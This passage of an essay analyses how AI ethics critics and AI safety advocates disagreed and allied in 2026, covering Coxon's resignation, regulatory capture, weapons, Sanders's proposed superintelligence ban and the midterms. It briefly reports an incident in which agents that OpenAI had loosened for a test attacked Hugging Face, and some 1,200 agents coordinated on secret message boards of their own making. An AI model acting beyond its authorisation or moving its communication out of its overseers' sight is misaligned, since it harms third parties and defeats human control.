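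Gebru also thinks rich men worry about extinction because they are too privileged to imagine anything else harming them. She recalled that when she asked Musk in 2015 whether climate change wasn't the real existential risk, he replied that climate change would not kill everyone, but AI could. She called the quarrel of 2026 the "same old, same old", with more money behind it. She also said the companies were now using the danger as an excuse not to sell shares, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic going public.

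Emily Bender was just as blunt in El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026). Asked whether the apocalyptic warnings were a business strategy, she said yes. She again argued that doomers and boosters tell the same story, and added that its purpose is to make people buy the product as soon as possible. She also blamed journalists for asking only whether these supposedly all-powerful machines will be good or bad.

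Her objection to who counts as an expert is part of the same argument. She told Prospect that she wants "many different kinds of expertise" to counter the companies' power, not just the testimony of people who work for them. This is a good point about Coxon. Someone who has worked at two laboratories can usefully describe how careful they are, but has no special knowledge of whether a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, also worries that laws built around "a future fantasy" leave the technology already in use ungoverned.

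Richard Seymour made the most developed version of the case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He called the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, but he argues that the danger itself becomes the reason to build, because conscientious developers tell themselves that less scrupulous ones will otherwise get there first.

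That argument depends on the warnings helping the industry, and the evidence for that is mixed. Companies have kept raising money while their staff talked of extinction. But VandeHei and Allen describe the laboratories as panicking after Coxon's post, afraid that both parties would rush to restrain them before an election. Coxon also told people that his former employers were irresponsible, which seems unlikely to help them sell their products.

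Seymour's technical argument is that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat. In this view, researchers may describe its behaviour as goal-seeking to help predict it, but they are wrong to treat that description as a cause that can generate further goals, such as self-preservation. A safety researcher could accept this and still worry, because a system can do damage by behaving as if it had a goal. The Hugging Face attack shows where the two sides disagree. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026) summarises Seymour's view that OpenAI had connected its agents to digital tools and loosened their restrictions for a test, so the agents did what OpenAI had set them up to do. But OpenAI had not approved an attack on another company. For Hugging Face, whether the agents "wanted" anything matters less than whether OpenAI could have predicted and stopped them.

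### Two versions of regulatory capture

Critics on the right and the left both accused AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve it instead of the public, but they meant nearly opposite things. David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". As The Nation explains the charge, frightened politicians would pass rules that let the existing companies control the technology as a permanent cartel. Gebru thinks the companies want hardly any rules, only self-regulation and protection from existing law.

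If Sacks is right, the leading companies should ask for strict requirements that smaller rivals can't afford, whereas if Gebru is right, they should prefer promises that nobody can enforce. The standards signed at the White House on 29 September fit Gebru's account better because they are voluntary. *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (Goodman, 2026) lists Musk, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among those present. But companies had also asked the government to regulate them, which is closer to what Sacks expected. The companies may want different things from each other, or they may want strict rules on some subjects and none on others.

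Sara Hooker, a former Google employee who co-founded the AI company Adaption, fears a third outcome, in which a few large companies set the pace and everyone else loses access. She told NDTV that extinction isn't a credible risk and that nobody can call for a halt while claiming to be the only one responsible enough to continue. She also recalled that Altman once thought GPT-2, an early, weak language model, was too dangerous to release. That false alarm is a reason to ask for evidence when similar warnings are made, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

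None of these accusations shows how dangerous AI is, because a company can lobby for a safety rule that would hurt its competitors even when the danger is real.

### From biased software to weapons

In 2026, critics often used "real harms" to mean something different from what it had meant in 2023. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic begins with examples from war. In spring 2026, an American military analyst used a chatbot to help write a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had taken off to support a boarding before officials realised the mistake. Marcetic also blames trust in the targeting software Maven for part of the chain of errors behind an American strike that killed schoolgirls in Iran. He then turns to students who let chatbots do their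 thinking.

The Nation focused mainly on weapons. It described Lavender, a system that, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, the Israeli army used to list people to kill in Gaza. It argued that the software was under human control, so a debate about machines that disobey misses the danger. Common Dreams' *AI as War, Surveillance, and Environmental Disaster* also put weapons first.

Gebru's own list of concerns changed less. In September she still named bias and misinformation, according to MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*. Later, in a CNN interview reported in Fakti's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*, she objected that talk of security and rivalry with China draws attention away from discrimination and opaque decisions.

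| When | Who | Harms they emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Alex Hanna and Emily Bender | Wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography |
| 2023 | Timnit Gebru, Bender and their co-authors | Exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media, concentrated power |
| September 2026 | Branko Marcetic | False military intelligence, targeting in war, students' loss of skills |
| September 2026 | Richard Seymour | Lower wages, resources used by data centres, fraud, sabotage |
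| September 2026 | Gebru | Bias, misinformation |
| November 2026 | Gebru | Discrimination, opaque decisions, concentrated power |

Weapons have therefore become more prominent, but mostly because political journalists joined the argument and brought their own subjects. Weapons were not new to AI ethics either. Gebru discussed the technology industry's relationship to Israel's campaign in Gaza in The Nation's *AI Hype Distracted Us From Real Problems* (2024). The emphasis on particular groups of people has partly faded in the magazines. Meredith Whittaker named black people, women, disabled people and people in countries close to climate catastrophe when she made the distraction argument in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, while Marcetic writes about a danger to everyone.

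AI agents have become only a small part of the critics' concerns. Hooker mentions agents with access to people's bank accounts, and Seymour warns that criminals could exploit badly protected systems for blackmail and attacks on infrastructure. Both worry about misuse or carelessness, and neither expects agents to seize control.

Military use of AI makes present harm harder to separate from catastrophe. Marcetic points out that a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten human survival. His argument starts from a chatbot's error and doesn't assume that AI is intelligent. A safety researcher and a capability sceptic could both want to keep chatbots out of military intelligence, the researcher because the models may become too capable to control and the sceptic because they make things up.

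### Critics who disagree with one another

Some left-wing writers took the warnings seriously. Marcetic himself wrote that it was reasonable to worry about rogue agents and a future superintelligence, and that opinions on extinction don't divide along neat ideological lines. The Nation published a rebuttal as well as the critics' articles, though its readers might have expected only scepticism. The rebuttal, *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, lists the summer's hacks, urges readers to be afraid and calls for aggressive regulation. Its main evidence is an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, which found that some 1,200 agents had communicated on secret message boards they had built themselves. Ajeya Cotra, one of the report's researchers, had the impression that the incident was more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

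Gary Marcus held both positions within a few days. In a passage quoted by Science and Culture's *Who Benefits from Apocalyptic Claims About AI?* (2026), he doubted that the "so-called Doomers" understood how to change anything, and complained that they had raised perhaps a billion dollars. But he also called Coxon's account of thinking inside two laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)", though he disagreed about the timing. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* approved of this middle position. It ridiculed insiders for trading personal estimates of the probability of extinction, and criticised the mostly left-leaning AI critics who had reflexively dismissed Coxon.

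Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI*, written early in 2026, quotes left-wing writers who call language models word-guessing programs and treat the question of what they can do as settled. The science-fiction writer Cory Doctorow used the phrase "spicy autocomplete machine". The article argues that the left had convinced itself to hate, mock and ignore AI all at once. Sanders was the main exception at the time, and by the autumn more people on the left had joined him.

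Garrison Lovely's book *Obsolete*, reviewed in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), sorts the debate into worriers, critics and accelerationists. He then adds "reformers", who refuse to choose between present harms and possible catastrophes and trace both to competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability. His examples are chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves and a future AGI that threatens security. In each case, a company may release a product too early because a rival might release one first. The theory covers harms that come from haste, but it explains much less about bias that an unhurried company would also build in, or about a safety problem that nobody knows how to solve at any speed.

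Priorities have not clearly hardened. Gebru and Bender rank the dangers much as they did in 2023, so their interviews are evidence that the disagreement has lasted, but not that it has widened. More writers now hold mixed positions. *Jacobin* published pieces by Seymour, Marcetic and Lovely's reviewer within about two weeks in September.

### Contempt and good faith

Hostility between the camps is harder to judge. Nobody surveyed either community in 2023 or 2026, so the only remaining evidence is tone. Gebru told Duran that she felt as if she were in a zombie apocalypse, trying to work out who had not yet been bitten by the story of machine gods. Duran called the Berkeley circle that produced much of that story a cult.

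Some people who take AI risk seriously were no kinder. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a sceptic about AI doom, turned down the blogger Scott Alexander's challenge to a public debate because he considered such events confrontational. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander joked in reply that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, but he also seriously called Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker isn't part of AI ethics, so the quarrel shows anger at sceptics in general more than at researchers of present harms.

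There are also signs that the division has softened. Critics in 2023 often treated extinction warnings as cynical, and Bender still does, but Seymour granted that Coxon was sincere. In 2023 Gebru and her co-authors attacked longtermism by name, while her 2026 interviews concentrate on company heads and billionaires. Coxon had accused the same companies of irresponsibility. The overlap is limited, since Gebru counts Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to AI safety, among the billionaires who spread the extinction story. The best-known critics sound about as contemptuous as they did three years earlier, and there is no good evidence that their contempt has spread to ordinary researchers or that it has faded.

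The harshest treatment of Coxon came from the political right. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, and that three well-known advocates of AI regulation reposted his announcement within 15 minutes. He had also arranged a feature in The Wall Street Journal. Townhall quotes a commentator who called effective altruism a cult, as Duran had from the left. Coxon told Fox News's Bret Baier that he had not worked with anyone else on the announcement.

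The scholarship does tie Coxon to the main donors in AI safety, and the newspaper feature shows that he planned his exit. Neither is surprising in someone who worries about extinction and wants people to hear about it. The quick reposts could mean that friends knew in advance, or only that people who follow AI news closely saw it early. Townhall concedes that none of this disproves what he said. His critics also disagreed on basic facts. One claimed he had spent less than two months at Anthropic, while VandeHei and Allen said four.

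### Sanders's programme

Sanders did more than any other prominent politician to combine the two communities' demands. In November 2025, according to Colorado Politics' *Sanders warns AI spells ‘crazy’ implications for warfare and humanity* (2025), he feared robot soldiers would make it easier to start wars, wanted to break up companies such as OpenAI, and worried about teenagers who rely on AI for company. Bowden's *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* reports that the next month he asked how people would feed their families if there were no jobs, and whether Musk or Zuckerberg lost any sleep over it.

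Sanders also proposed a moratorium on data centres. On 3 September 2026, five days before Coxon resigned, he floated a ban on superintelligence, saying that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" should not decide humanity's future (Walker, 2026, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*). The bill he unveiled on 23 September would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until new federal safety rules exist (Fortune, 2026, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*).

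The question of who decides connects the parts of his argument. Workers didn't choose automation, towns didn't choose nearby data centres, and nobody voted for superintelligence. A supporter can therefore accept one part without the others, so someone who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still want a say over power stations and warehouse automation.

Gebru was not persuaded. According to MDZ, she complained that politicians rely on press releases about AI's mathematical feats instead of asking mathematicians, and that Sanders introduces bills ever sooner after such announcements, which produces badly written laws. Her concern about drafting is reasonable, because a ban on superintelligence needs a definition that a court could apply. But Sanders had been calling for a pause for nine months, so the latest announcement doesn't explain his position.

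Both communities can oppose data centres, but for different reasons. Residents complain about noise, land and electricity costs, regardless of what the computers inside can do, while people who fear losing control of AI may want fewer data centres because advanced models need them. If local opposition pushes a project into the next state, the residents have what they wanted, but safety campaigners have gained nothing.

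Republicans who reject any slowdown have also taken up the issue. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI would let China win the race, but the House prepared to vote on the Ratepayer Protection Act, which is meant to protect households from higher energy costs caused by data centres. Such a law would address one local complaint while letting construction continue, so it could divide residents worried about bills from campaigners who want to stop the building.

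Trade unions had already worked with safety organisations. *Obsolete* describes the Service Employees International Union siding with Musk against both Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen, as it did over California's SB 1047. A law that makes developers answerable for their systems is useful to workers who expect employers to use those systems against them.

### Two broad coalitions

The Future of Life Institute, which wrote the 2023 pause letter, has since looked for allies well outside computer science. Its October 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for it and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* lists signatories who agree on little else. They include Prince Harry, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck,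 Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and five Nobel laureates. Transformer discloses that its publisher receives donations from the institute.

The statement demanded more than the pause letter but drew a wider range of people, perhaps because signing it didn't require a view on how soon superintelligence might arrive. This breadth doesn't mean it united AI ethics and AI safety, however. None of the people Transformer names is from the group around Gebru and Bender, who would have had to sign a text about a technology they consider imaginary.

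On 15 September 2026 the institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reports that nearly 300 people filled a ballroom to hear Sanders and then Steve Bannon. Sanders said that society shouldn't let companies keep improving a technology whose makers admit they are losing control of it, and hoped that Trump and President Xi Jinping would negotiate a pause. Bannon said "We're not doomers" but opposed letting technology executives act without limits. He wanted to remove Chinese nationals from American laboratories and stop the exchange of chips and knowledge.

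The two men could probably agree on a regulator or on making companies liable, but their goals for China conflict. Xi has little reason to sign a treaty with a country that is expelling Chinese researchers and cutting off his supply of chips. This conflict matters for any pause, because a pause in one country depends on what the other does. The two men can more easily work together to block a bill they both dislike than to write one.

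Some of the institute's 33 "pro-human" principles would suit either community, including that humans must stay in charge of AI and that companies must answer for its effects. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. She and Sanders brought an older argument about corporate power to the subject, one that many AI ethics researchers share.

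### Restraint against acceleration

By late 2026, whether people wanted AI companies restrained or sped up often predicted their political behaviour better than whether they sided with ethics or safety. Lovely notes that alliances shift with the question. Critics agree with worriers that the industry should be restrained, and with accelerationists that hypothetical catastrophes shouldn't determine policy. Sacks and Seymour could both accuse Anthropic of exploiting fear, but Sacks wants fewer rules for AI companies and Seymour wants the public to pay more attention to their power.

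Andreessen, his fellow investor Ben Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, founded an accelerationist super PAC called Leading the Future. It may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as it doesn't co-ordinate with candidates. According to TPR, it supports candidates who favour AI and campaigns against those who advocate regulating it. It therefore has reason to oppose both candidates who want to audit hiring software and those who want to ban superintelligence. Brockman's involvement also gives critics a fair reason to doubt OpenAI, whose chief executive had endorsed a slowdown. Greg Casar, who is working with Sanders on the ban, has urged Democrats to refuse AI billionaires' money, according to a headline in Truthout.

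The Trump administration treated the fear that AI could cause human extinction as an enemy ideology. In September, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Trump said the only control AI needed was a strong and intelligent president, and spoke of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. Vice-President JD Vance suspected that companies' requests for regulation were a Trojan horse.

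Trump's phrase grouped together two movements with mostly separate members. PJ Media's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) did the same when it listed data centres and AI with climate change and "systemic racism" as panics the left had manufactured. Such attacks could bring the movements together, because a local campaigner against a data centre and an alignment researcher now have the same opponents. They could also make each movement more eager to distance itself from the other, as Bannon did with the doomers. It is too early to know which reaction is more common.

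### The parties and the midterms

The division has hardened most visibly along party lines. In 2023 Republican and Democratic voters feared extinction from AI about equally, but by the autumn of 2026 Democrats feared it much more. Politicians split the same way after Coxon's post. Prominent Democrats shared it and the president denounced the fears behind it, while commentators on the right accused its author of being a plant. In the blog post *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, Althouse (2026) sympathized with some of those suspicions but regretted that AI was becoming a left-right issue, and compared it to climate change.

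The comparison has limits. Cruz called for guardrails, and Bannon attacked AI companies more fiercely than many Democrats did. The two communities also don't divide along party lines. Democrats such as Warren and Casar have taken up concerns about both control and corporate power, and the administration opposes regulation motivated by either. If partisan sorting continues, it is more likely to put ethics and safety researchers in the same party's coalition than in opposing ones. Safety advocates have more to lose from that, because they want a treaty or a law that would survive a change of president.

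The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 were the first large test of these alignments. Duran, an ally of the industry's critics in AI ethics, wrote that voters had delivered a "crushing blow" to Silicon Valley's hopes of dominance. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the extinction statement, reported in the title of its newsletter that the midterms favoured candidates who backed AI regulation. People on both sides of the old division therefore welcomed the result.

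Both also wanted that result, and candidates who favour regulation can win for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the president's party usually losing seats in midterms. Researchers could learn more by comparing races in which Leading the Future spent heavily with similar races in which it did not. They would have to account for how the super PAC chose its races, because a committee that backs likely winners will look influential even if its advertisements changed no votes.
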